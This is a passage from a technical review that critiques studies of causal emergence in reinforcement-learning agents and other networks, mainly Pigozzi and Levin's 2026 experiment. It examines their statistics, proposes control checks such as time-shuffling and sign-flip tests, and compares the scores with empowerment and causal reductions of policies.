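The journal published a correction in February 2026. Pigozzi and Levin cite it in their reinforcement learning paper and still report that conditioning increases causal emergence, so they evidently stand by the direction of the effect. The corrected version is the right source for the effect's size.

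Training a neural network policy changes its weights, whereas conditioning a gene network changes only its activity and leaves its connections the same. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, a 2025 preprint, shows that further stimuli can erase the memories formed by conditioning, again without altering the connections, and reports that the gains in causal emergence are not lost. If so, a high value shows that a network was trained at some point, but not that it still remembers what it learned.

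### Networks that forecast

In *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026) studied learning in reservoir computers that forecast chaotic systems. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network whose recurrent connections stay fixed, while training adjusts only the weights that turn the network's activity into an output. They based the fixed connections on a map of 100 regions of the human cortex. They measured Ψ with the network's forecast as the feature V and its individual neurons as the parts.

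They then evolved populations of 100 networks over 3,000 generations, varying settings such as the properties of the reservoir's connections. When they selected for accurate forecasts, Ψ rose in all ten populations. When they selected for high Ψ in ten other populations, forecasting errors fell, apart from some brief spikes.

Part of this link is expected because V is the forecast. Ψ rises when V predicts its own next value well, and a good forecast of a smoothly changing system usually does. But Ψ also rose because individual neurons predicted less, which doesn't follow from accuracy alone.

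Tolle and colleagues also tested 4,000 randomly chosen configurations on six chaotic systems. When Ψ was positive, the median forecast success rate was above 80%. On some systems, other networks succeeded without a positive Ψ. For one fixed configuration, more training data reduced errors and made a positive Ψ more likely. This is the closest of these results to a claim about learning, although the networks don't act on the systems they forecast.

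### The 2026 experiment

Pigozzi and Levin trained agents in six environments, which they rank from simplest to most complex:

- **Pendulum:** keep a pole upright by applying a turning force.
- **Lunar Lander:** land a craft on a pad by firing its engines.
- **BipedalWalker:** walk as far as possible on two legs in two dimensions.
- **Walker2D:** walk with a simulated two-legged body made of seven parts.
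- **Ant:** walk with a four-legged body made of nine parts.
- **Crafter:** survive, gather resources and fight off enemies in a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft.

Pigozzi and Levin trained agents with two learning algorithms in each of six environments. One was always proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's actions. The other, which also reuses older experience, was a deep Q-network (DQN) in Lunar Lander and Crafter, where the agent chooses from a list of actions, and soft actor-critic (SAC) in the other four. Each algorithm trained both feed-forward policies and policies with a recurrent layer. Ten random seeds per combination gave 40 runs per environment and 240 in all. Each run used the software's default settings and lasted a million steps, which Pigozzi and Levin say was long enough for most runs to solve the task and for performance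 to level off.

Researchers asked whether the score merely repeats simpler measurements of the hidden layer, whether it changes in the direction of higher reward, and whether its early values predict the final reward.

### Overlap with simpler measures

Pigozzi and Levin compared the score with five standard measures of the hidden layer: its entropy, mutual information, autocorrelation, effective dimension (roughly, how many independent directions the activity varies in) and magnitude. They computed the rank correlation between the score and each measure in every run, then calculated the share of correlations that were significant at the 5% level. The highest share was 6%, for autocorrelation in Pendulum, and most shares were close to zero. They conclude that the score captures something new.

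These shares are suspiciously low. A test at the 5% level should give a significant result about 5% of the time even for unrelated quantities, and more often for quantities that drift during training, because successive checkpoints, like successive generations of animats, aren't independent. The 6% figure also can't be a share of 40 runs, since two runs are 5% and three are 7.5%. Pigozzi and Levin may have counted something other than runs, left some out, or applied a correction they don't describe.

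The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Pigozzi and Levin's later interpretation of the score as a low-dimensional summary of several standard measures. A summary would normally correlate with at least some of the measures it summarises. The score could depend on them only in combination, but they don't test this.

### Alignment with reward

To find out whether the score moves in the direction of better performance, Pigozzi and Levin compute what they call reward alignment:

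1. Describe each trajectory of scores by its descriptors, such as its range and number of peaks.
2. Compress the descriptors into two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Each trajectory is now a point e on a plane.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts reward from the point's position. Its coefficients form an arrow, w, that points towards higher predicted reward.
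4. Compare w with the direction in which the point moves.

The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The global score uses the arrow from the first point to the last:

global alignment = w · (e(T) − e(0)) / (‖w‖ ‖e(T) − e(0)‖)

The local score is the average of the same cosine taken over each step, from e(t) to e(t+1). Pigozzi and Levin define T as the length of an episode, but they interpret the score in terms of changes over training, so the points are presumably successive checkpoints.

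The last column of the table is not from the paper. It gives the chance that a single random direction on a plane would align with w at least as closely, in either sense:

| Environment | Global alignment | Local alignment | Chance for a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.99 | 0.00 | 9% |
| Lunar Lander | 1.00 | 0.00 | 6% |
| BipedalWalker | 0.86 | 0.00 | 34% |
| Walker2D | 0.35 | 0.03 | 77% |
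| Ant | 0.49 | 0.02 | 67% |
| Crafter | −0.95 | 0.00 | 20% |

Pigozzi and Levin interpret the large global scores and negligible local ones as a sign that the hidden layer reorganises slowly as the agent learns, while step-by-step changes are noisy or cancel out. They suggest that the Crafter result is negative because agents spend more time exploring early in that task.

High alignment does not mean causal emergence rises as the agent learns. None of the eight descriptors records how high the scores are, so adding 1 nat to every score would leave all eight unchanged. The gene network study reported an increase in causal emergence, but this analysis can't show whether the same happens in reinforcement learning.

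### How much the alignment scores can show

In two dimensions, two random directions have an absolute cosine above 0.86 about a third of the time, so BipedalWalker's result would be unremarkable as a single measurement. If the published values are averages over 40 runs, they are much stronger evidence, because the average of 40 random cosines would usually be within 0.22 of zero. Pigozzi and Levin don't specify how they combined the runs. Their global scores were significantly higher than scores from random projections. They also tried two to eight dimensions and describe the results as robust. Large cosines are rarer by chance in more dimensions, so similar values there would be stronger evidence, but the paper reports only the two-dimensional values.

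Causal emergence beat random projections, but its global scores did not differ significantly from those of the standard measures. Many other properties of a hidden layer also change as a policy improves, and beating random projections doesn't distinguish the part-whole score from those other properties.

Removing time trends causes another difficulty. Reward and the descriptors could both drift during training without being related, so Pigozzi and Levin fit a straight line over time to the reward and to each coordinate of e, and analyse only what remains. But the global score is supposed to measure long-term drift, and this step removes most of it.

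Suppose that a quantity is 0, 6, 9 and 10 at four checkpoints. The best-fitting straight line is 1.3, 4.6, 7.9 and 11.2 at those points, and subtracting it leaves −1.3, 1.4, 1.1 and −1.2. The quantity has risen by 10, but the last remainder is only 0.1 higher than the first. If the coordinates of e level off in this way, subtracting the line leaves a short arrow from start to finish, and small fluctuations can change its direction. This does not show up in the cosine, which ignores length. Pigozzi and Levin report comparable results without subtracting the line, but the original objection about shared drift applies to those results.

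The near-zero local scores suggest that the arrow from the start of a path to its end may be short. The steps along the path add up to this arrow, so if they were all the same length, the local score would equal the global score times the arrow's length divided by the total distance travelled. In Pendulum, the global score is 0.99 and the local score rounds to 0.00, so the arrow would be at most about 0.5% of the distance travelled. That is about a tenth of a step for a path of 21 checkpoints, or one step for a path of 201. But steps probably vary in length, and a few long ones towards higher reward could outweigh many short ones away from it. Plots of the paths would show whether the agents made a few large jumps or ended up almost where they began.

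The signs of the six scores are weak evidence by themselves. Five are positive, but at least five would be positive about 11% of the time if each sign were equally likely to be positive or negative. Pigozzi and Levin describe the −0.95 in Crafter as strong alignment in the opposite direction. But if a strong score of either sign supports the hypothesis, only a weak score could count against it, and the scores for Walker2D and Ant are fairly weak.

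The more complex environments also tend to have lower global alignment scores, with a rank correlation of −0.89 based on Pigozzi and Levin's ranking of complexity. Six environments are too few to establish a trend, and they did not plan this comparison, but the correlation is a reason not to assume that the strong results in Pendulum and Lunar Lander extend to more complicated agents.

Alignment did not differ significantly between feed-forward and recurrent policies, or between PPO and the other algorithms. Pigozzi and Levin take this to rule out effects of the experimental set-up. But their tests could have missed a real difference, and they don't report how large a difference would be consistent with their data. Their description also implies that they recorded the recurrent agents' activations before the signal reached the memory, in which case the similarity between architectures would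 be unsurprising.

### Predicting the final reward

The prediction test is more informative because it shows whether measurements from the first 200,000 steps, a fifth of each run, can predict how well the agent will eventually do. Pigozzi and Levin used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They divided the runs into five groups and tested the forest on each group after training it on the other four. The forest predicted the median reward over the last ten test episodes, and they judged it by the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values.

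The descriptors of causal emergence predicted final reward significantly better than the best single baseline in all six environments. When the random forest used all five baselines together, it predicted reward better than with causal emergence alone in four environments, equally well in one and worse in one. Adding causal emergence to the combined baselines improved the predictions in three environments and did not make them worse in the other three. Linear regression and small neural networks gave similar results to the random forest in the main comparison.

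The study's best evidence is that causal emergence outperformed the single baselines in all six environments. Adding it to the combined baselines also improved results, which suggests that it contains information they lack, at least in some tasks. But the comparison with single baselines may be uneven, since causal emergence enters the forest as eight descriptors. If each baseline entered as only one summary value, the forest had more information when it used causal emergence. Causal emergence did worse than the combined baselines in four environments, which fits this explanation but would also fit Pigozzi and Levin's view of the score as a summary.

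The paper also leaves unclear whether the forest was given runs from both algorithms together, which matters with only 40 runs per environment. Suppose that in some environment every SAC run ended with a higher reward than every PPO run. A forest that identified the algorithm from the hidden layer, and predicted one reward for SAC and another for PPO, would reach a rank correlation of about 0.87 without distinguishing better SAC runs from worse ones. Reward differences between the two architectures could have the same effect.

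If the predictions worked by recognising the algorithm, that would not by itself favour causal emergence over the baselines, which could also reveal the algorithm. But the result would then show only that the score differs between algorithms, not that integration early in training leads to success. Testing the predictions separately within each combination of algorithm and architecture would rule this out, but would leave only ten runs for each test.

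The reward that the agent has already earned is a more basic baseline, and it is missing. All five baselines are properties of the hidden layer. An agent that is ahead after a fifth of its training will often be ahead at the end, so early reward might predict final reward better than any of them. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that causal emergence is an indirect measure of how good the agent already is.

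The number of peaks, one of the descriptors, partly reflects how long an episode lasted, because a longer trajectory usually has more peaks. A walker that falls over has a short episode and a low reward, and an agent in Crafter that survives longer has more opportunities to score. The forest might therefore learn about survival from the peaks without using anything about integration. Episode length can't explain the result in Pendulum, where every episode has the same length.

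The significance tests probably also overstate the strength of the evidence. If the data contain one row per run, each of the five test groups has only eight runs, and a rank correlation over eight runs is very imprecise. The Mann-Whitney test that Pigozzi and Levin use assumes independent values, but the five results aren't independent because any two forests share most of their training data. Repeating the procedure with new random divisions would only produce more values from the same agents.

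Pigozzi and Levin say their study's main limitation is the range of conditions it covered. They plan to extend it to agents with world models, more complex bodies and procedurally generated tasks, which would show whether causal emergence predicts success in unfamiliar environments. They also want to measure the interaction between agent and environment, not just the agent. To find out whether causal emergence affects learning, they say they would have to alter it during training and see whether learning changed, which they haven't done.

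Testing the doubts about prediction wouldn't require any new training. Someone with the recorded runs could add early reward, episode length, algorithm and architecture to the baselines, then check whether causal emergence still improves the forecast. They could also look at the score itself, rather than the shape of its trajectory, to see whether it rises as the agents learn.

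## Testing whether a score reflects causal power

A part-whole score could predict an agent's reward perfectly and still not measure causal power, as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. The comparison that Pigozzi and Levin made with random projections doesn't reveal where the score comes from. The following checks would help, and most of them need no new training:

| Check | Failure it detects |
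|---|---|
| Untrained network | The architecture and the task produce the score without any learning |
| Time-shuffled recordings | The estimate is positive even when the present carries no information about the future |
| Phase-randomised recordings | The score reflects slow changes in separate signals |
| Episodes of equal length | The score reflects how long the agent survived |
| Second redundancy function | The score depends on how the analyst defines shared information |
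| Fixed set of visited states | The score changes because the agent visits different states |

### Running the checks

An untrained policy has the same layers as a trained one but random weights, so comparing the two can show whether a score depends on training. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, made this comparison for a language model, Pythia-1B. They used ΦID to measure synergy between its attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. Synergy was concentrated in the middle layers of the trained model but not at the earliest checkpoints, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the pattern.

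Training also tends to change the size of the weights, which could by itself affect a score. Tolle and colleagues controlled for this in their forecasting networks by randomly permuting the trained output weights, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. Someone studying an agent could permute the weights of its feature extractor in the same way.

In the time-shuffled check, the analyst randomly reorders the time steps of a recording, using the same order for every neuron. This preserves each neuron's values and the correlations between neurons at each moment, but the present no longer predicts what comes next. The true score is then zero, so any positive estimate is an error. A score can pass this check and still be too high, because shuffling also makes the signals change much faster, and chance correlations are less of a problem in fast signals than in slow ones.

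Phase randomisation preserves how slowly each signal changes. A Fourier transform breaks a recording into waves, each with a strength and a phase, which is the wave's position in time. Replacing the phases with random ones and recombining the waves gives a new recording with the same autocorrelation. Doing this separately for the two group averages removes any relationship between them but leaves each changing as slowly as before. As shown earlier, two slow but unrelated averages can score 0.83 nats. If the real pair scores no more than its randomised version, slow change is enough to explain the score.

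The phases of each average have to be randomised separately, because shifting both by the same random amounts would preserve every correlation that the Gaussian formula uses, so the score would barely change. Two averages can fail the check and still interact. In an earlier example, an interacting pair scored 0.19 nats and an equally slow unrelated pair scored 0.21.

Episode length matters because short recordings contain stronger chance correlations. If two unrelated neurons each have a correlation of 0.9 with their own previous value, they will appear to share about 0.05 nats of information in a recording of 100 steps, but only about 0.005 nats in one of 1,000. Cutting all recordings to the same number of steps removes this difference. Equal lengths may also be needed for the descriptors that Pigozzi and Levin use to predict reward. They calculate flatness by dividing a trajectory into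 intervals of 100 and checking how well the interval means fit the trajectory. If the trajectory covers one episode, a lander that crashes within 100 steps has only one interval, so its flatness is zero regardless of its neural activity.

Sas and colleagues note that different redundancy functions usually give qualitatively similar results in practice. But the check is only useful if the second function can give a different result from the first. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use the original function by Williams and Beer, which compares how much information each source provides about each outcome. For the two untouched light switches, it gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, as MMI does. Agreement between these two functions would be weak support for a score, because both count equal amounts of information as the same information.

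The last check separates changes in the network from changes in its inputs. As a lander learns, it stops tumbling and begins to descend upright, so its hidden layer receives different observations. The analyst can save sequences of observations from several agents and feed the same sequences to every checkpoint. If the score no longer changes from one checkpoint to the next, the earlier changes came from differences in the observations.

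A more revealing test is to replay an agent's own observations to it. A feed-forward policy produces the same activations during the replay as in the original episode, so its score is also the same. But its actions no longer affect what it observes next, so altering its activations would not change later ones. The score is therefore the same whether or not the activations influence the future. In a recurrent policy, each hidden state still affects the next during the replay, so this argument applies only to influence that passes through the environment.

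An experimenter can disturb the network instead of relying on passive recordings. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) describes this approach in networks of living neurons. The researchers estimated a synergy-based measure only from trials in which they stimulated the neurons, to capture the effects of outside inputs. For a recurrent agent, randomly overwriting the hidden state, as suggested earlier for effective information, could also supply the data for a part-whole score.

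### The same actions from different parts

Two agents can behave identically in every situation and still have different part-whole scores. Suppose that a policy computes its action, a, from its hidden activations, z, with a linear policy head:

a = Wz + b

Now multiply the activations by any invertible matrix M, and change the head's weights from W to WM⁻¹. The new activations are Mz, and the action is:

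a = (WM⁻¹)(Mz) + b = Wz + b

The two matrices cancel, so the agent takes the same actions, visits the same states, earns the same reward and would respond in the same way to any new situation. But each new hidden unit is a mixture of the old ones, so a measure that compares the whole with its parts may give a different result.

The simplest such change is to flip the sign of one unit. Suppose that a layer has four units carrying two unrelated signals, s and t, each with a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous value. Pigozzi and Levin's method groups units by mutual information, which ignores signs, so the groups are the same before and after the flip:

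| | Before | After flipping unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units 1 and 2 | s and −s | s and s |
| Units 3 and 4 | t and t | t and t |
| Averages of the two groups | 0 and t | s and t |
| Part-whole score | 0 | 0.83 nats |

Before the flip, units 1 and 2 cancel out, so the first average carries no information and the score is zero. After the flip, the two averages are unrelated slow signals. The flip raises the score by 0.83 nats but doesn't change the agent's behavior.

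This test is easy to run on existing data. An analyst can multiply a random selection of the 64 recorded neurons by −1, recompute the score, and repeat this a thousand times. If the scores vary as much across these repeats as they do between good and bad agents, the differences between agents mean little. Replacing each group's average with its first principal component, the weighted combination that varies most, would solve this particular problem, because flipping a neuron's sign then also flips its weight.

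The problem can also arise without averaging. Suppose a layer has two neurons, each counted as a part. One carries the slow signal s, and the other carries noise that is new at every step. The score is zero because the first neuron alone provides all the information about the layer's future. If the layer is rotated so that one neuron carries (s + noise)/√2 and the other carries (s − noise)/√2, together they still provide 0.83 nats, but each alone provides only 0.26, so the score is 0.57 nats. The rotation changes only how the information is divided between the neurons, while the total information about the layer's future and the agent's actions stay the same.

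The original and transformed agents cause the same external events, so a score that differs between them can't measure causal power as Pigozzi and Levin define it. It could still measure how an agent is organised internally.

### Are neurons the natural parts?

A defender of the score can reply that dividing the layer into neurons is better than dividing it in other ways. Neurons in a brain are separate cells whose connections a surgeon can cut, whereas nobody can cut out the sum of two neurons. When He et al. compute integrated information, they similarly treat a network's units as its causal substrate, following examples from Tononi's theory.

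The reply is somewhat persuasive for artificial networks too. Each neuron usually applies a nonlinear function, such as tanh, to its own input. An arbitrary mixture of neurons can't generally replace the original ones without an extra layer, so the network's design does make the neurons special. A recurrent network applies the function at every step, so it would have to undo and redo the mixture each time.

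Even with neurons as the parts, sign flips can still change the score. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and bias flips the sign of its activation. Flipping the signs of its outgoing weights as well keeps the agent's action the same. The resulting network has the same architecture, and training could just as easily have produced it. Both networks have real neurons, so choosing neurons as the parts gives no reason to prefer one score to the other.

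The reply is a better defence of a score that treats all 64 neurons as the parts, which Pigozzi and Levin don't use. Flipping a neuron's sign doesn't change that score, because the neuron carries the same information whether its values are positive or negative. The score changes only when the neurons are averaged in groups, and there is no physical reason to treat those averages as the agent's parts. Even with neurons as the parts, two networks that behave identically but are arranged differently inside could have different scores. That would be reasonable for a measure of organisation, as it is for integrated information, but the difference in scores would have no effect on what the agents do.

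### Empowerment

Some measures avoid this problem because they don't use the hidden layer at all. One is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what it later senses:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is an action or a planned sequence of actions, and S′ is the sensor reading that follows. The maximum is over every possible set of probabilities for choosing the actions. They don't depend on the agent's usual behaviour, and Klyubin and colleagues describe the agent as having "free will". In a survey also titled *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain that choosing actions this way is an intervention in Pearl's sense, which rules out a common cause of the action and its outcome.

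In the four-cell world, where an agent chooses between room A and room B, empowerment is 1 bit in every cell because the agent's action determines only the room. The agent can reach all four cells, but it can't choose among the three in room A. Empowerment doesn't depend on the policy, so an agent that always goes to cell 4 has the same empowerment as one that tosses a coin.

If actions always have the outcomes the agent expects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. In the corridor version of the four-cell world, the agent can reach all four cells in three moves from any starting cell, so its empowerment over three moves is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Over the same three moves, an agent that always walks right has an effective information of zero, because it ends up at the goal wherever it starts. Empowerment measures the choices available to the agent,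 while effective information measures how much its starting point affects where its policy takes it.

When outcomes are uncertain, the action probabilities that maximize the mutual information between the action and the next state may be unequal. Suppose that in the four-cell world "go to B" fails half the time and puts the agent in a random cell of room A. Choosing both actions equally often gives 0.31 bits. Choosing "go to B" 40% of the time gives 0.32 bits, the maximum. For larger problems, standard software finds the best probabilities by repeatedly adjusting them.

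Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment measures the influence an agent could have, not the influence it actually exerts. *Active Inference* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that an agent has fewer choices available once it selects actions to pursue an objective. A deterministic policy leaves only one action in each state, and empowerment restricted to that action is zero.

Planning is more realistic when later actions can depend on what the agent has seen. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses this kind of planning to measure people's influence in an environment they share with a robot. The behaviour that gives the maximum is still used only to score a state, not to predict what the person will do.

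Empowerment is therefore a good measure of the control an agent could have, but a poor measure of what it has learned to do with that control. If someone disconnects the agent's controls, empowerment correctly falls to zero, while the effective information of the closed-loop chain can be at its maximum. Training can change an agent's average empowerment by changing which states it visits. For example, a lander has more options under a policy that keeps it in the air, where its engines still work, than under one that crashes it. But high empowerment doesn't imply high reward, and Salge and colleagues point out that an agent seeking only empowerment will ignore a goal if reaching it doesn't increase its options.

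### Causal reductions of policies

Another approach is to interfere slightly with a trained policy and see which parts of its behaviour affect the reward. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) do this by adding a small random number to every action before the environment receives it. The policy stays fixed, but its later actions can change because each disturbance alters what it observes next.

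The recordings of states, actions and rewards make up the micro-level of their model. The macro-level has only two variables, a cause Z and the total reward Y. The method learns two functions:

- τ turns an episode's states and actions into a value of Z.
- ω turns the random changes to the actions into a change in Z.

Suppose a task has two actions, and adding 1 to the first raises the total reward by 2, while adding 1 to the second lowers it by 1. Then ω can be twice the change to the first action minus the change to the second. Adding 1 to the first and 2 to the second has no effect on Z, so the macro-level model correctly predicts no change in the reward.

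Kekić and colleagues train both functions so that the two levels respond to interventions in the same way. Disturbing the actions and then summarising the episode should give nearly the same distribution of Z and Y as changing Z directly in the macro-level model. This is stricter than predicting the reward from recordings, because the model must also correctly predict what happens when someone changes the actions.

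They build τ and ω from simple curves to keep the results readable, so that a map shows which values of each variable matter at which time. They also assume that Z has a linear effect on Y and that the noise is Gaussian. For some systems, they prove that an exact reduction is unique apart from the scale and zero point of Z. The method recovered the known answer in ten artificial systems of this kind, but real tasks may not meet the assumptions.

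In Pendulum, Kekić and colleagues found that one policy earned a higher average reward when the pole started at the bottom right and swung clockwise (−28.0) than when it started at the bottom left and swung anticlockwise (−30.4). The task is symmetrical, so this difference must come from the policy. Another policy sometimes let the pole tip over in one direction and had to swing it all the way round again. The function ω showed that pushing more in the opposite direction near the end of an episode would help.

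Another analysis used a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. The arm received more reward when it swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and less when it swung forward too early. Balls were harder to return if they travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced near the net. The positions of 400 missed balls supported this last finding.

Kekić and colleagues disturb the actions but not the ball, so their conclusion about difficult balls depends on natural variation between shots. The conclusion about the pendulum's starting position is safer because the simulator chooses that position at random. Their method explains only one target at a time, and image-based tasks such as Crafter would need extra processing.

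A causal reduction identifies a large-scale pattern in an agent's behaviour and tests what happens when that pattern changes, which a part-whole score doesn't do. It would also be the same for any two agents whose hidden layers differ only by an invertible transformation, since it uses only the agents' states, actions and rewards. But it doesn't provide a causal emergence score. Kekić and colleagues don't ask whether the macro-level has more causal power than the micro-level, and their macro-level variable depends on what they want to explain.

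Researchers could extend the method to the hidden layer by adding small random numbers to the activations instead of the actions. The macro-level variable would then describe which combination of neurons affects the reward. Transforming the layer would change how that combination is written but not its effect. Comparing the combination's influence with that of individual neurons would test the whole's causal power more directly than predicting one activation from another.

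### Changing the score during training

The intervention that Pigozzi and Levin leave to future work is hard to design. An experimenter can't set the score directly, because it is calculated from the activations. She has to change the network to raise or lower the score. Many different changes could do this, and the effect may depend on which one she chooses, as with an instruction to set a group of states.

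A change in some averaged scores is not enough by itself to change learning. Suppose an experimenter copies an untrained tanh network and flips the signs of some hidden neurons and their connections. The copy behaves identically but can have a different score. If both networks then train with the same random numbers, their updates match except for the flipped signs, and they continue to behave identically apart from rounding errors. This holds for ordinary gradient descent and for Adam, a widely used optimiser. The two agents can therefore have different scores throughout training and still earn the same reward.

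A useful experiment has to change the score in a way that could matter. One design would be:

1. Choose a version of the score that passes the earlier checks and doesn't change when neurons' signs flip.
2. Train an agent partway and make four copies.
3. Continue training the first copy normally. Give the second a bonus for raising the score and the third a bonus for lowering it.
4. Give the fourth a bonus of similar size for an irrelevant property of the layer, such as activity along a randomly chosen direction.
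5. Penalise the last three copies if their entropy, mutual information, autocorrelation, effective dimension or magnitude departs from that of the first.
6. Compare the reward that the copies earn from the task, leaving out the bonuses.
7. Repeat the experiment with many agents in several tasks.

The experiment needs the copy with the irrelevant bonus because any additional objective can disturb learning. If all three bonuses reduce the reward by the same amount, the change in score probably didn't cause the drop. If raising the score helps, lowering it hurts and the irrelevant bonus does neither, the property behind the score is likely to affect performance. The experimenter should also estimate the final scores by a method that training didn't use, because a network can learn to exploit errors in the estimator.

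Keeping the other measures fixed makes the question testable, but narrower than whether causal power helps learning. With MMI, if the amount that both parts jointly predict stays the same, the score can rise only if the more predictive part predicts less on its own. The experiment would then test whether spreading predictive information across the parts helps learning.

Tolle and colleagues came close to changing a score directly. They selected forecasting networks for high Ψ and found that the networks' errors fell. But they did not hold the networks' other properties fixed, and they state that they use "causal power" to mean predictive power.

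Other researchers have changed related quantities during training. *SynIB* (2026) describes a method for training networks that combine several types of input, aimed at examples that require information from more than one type. Under ordinary training, errors on new examples of this kind grew even as training errors fell. The new method closed this gap, and the network correctly classified 88.6% of these examples and 98.3% of all examples. The synergy here is between inputs that identify a label, not between neurons that predict their own future, so the result doesn't show that a higher part-whole score would help an agent.

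*Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) reports an experiment on recurrent networks that had to remember two bits. The researchers trained 20 networks with an additional objective that minimised mutual information and 20 without it. All 40 met the success criterion of more than 90% correct outputs. The objective didn't prevent learning, but the task was too easy to reveal any benefit. An experiment on causal emergence would need either to use tasks that agents sometimes fail or to compare how quickly agents learn.

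Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence from reinforcement learning, although their agents were language models solving mathematical problems. They recorded the strength of each attention head's output while a model wrote 100 tokens, the short pieces of text that it produces one at a time. They then ranked the heads by how synergistic, relative to redundant, their interactions with other heads were. They measured synergy with the ΦID piece that Rosas and colleagues call causal decoupling.

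Switching off heads in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' output more than switching them off in a random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter also reduced accuracy on a mathematics benchmark more than adding noise to redundant or random heads. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train only half of the heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training the most synergistic half gave significantly higher accuracy than training the most redundant half or a random half. With supervised learning, in which a model learns from worked answers, the choice of half made no significant difference.

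These interventions show that the ranking identifies heads that matter. But they changed heads with high scores rather than the scores themselves. Synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers and redundant ones mostly in the early and late layers, so the results could reflect a head's position instead of its synergy. The random half doesn't remove this problem because it contains heads from every layer. Each training condition also had only five runs, and the researchers reported each run's best checkpoint, chosen by accuracy on the benchmark itself.

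Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the synergistic core is a primary driver of performance, but this evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. They could test whether the heads' position explains the result by choosing equal numbers of synergistic and redundant heads from each layer. To test the effect of synergy itself, they would also have to raise or lower it in the same heads and see whether the model learned better or worse.
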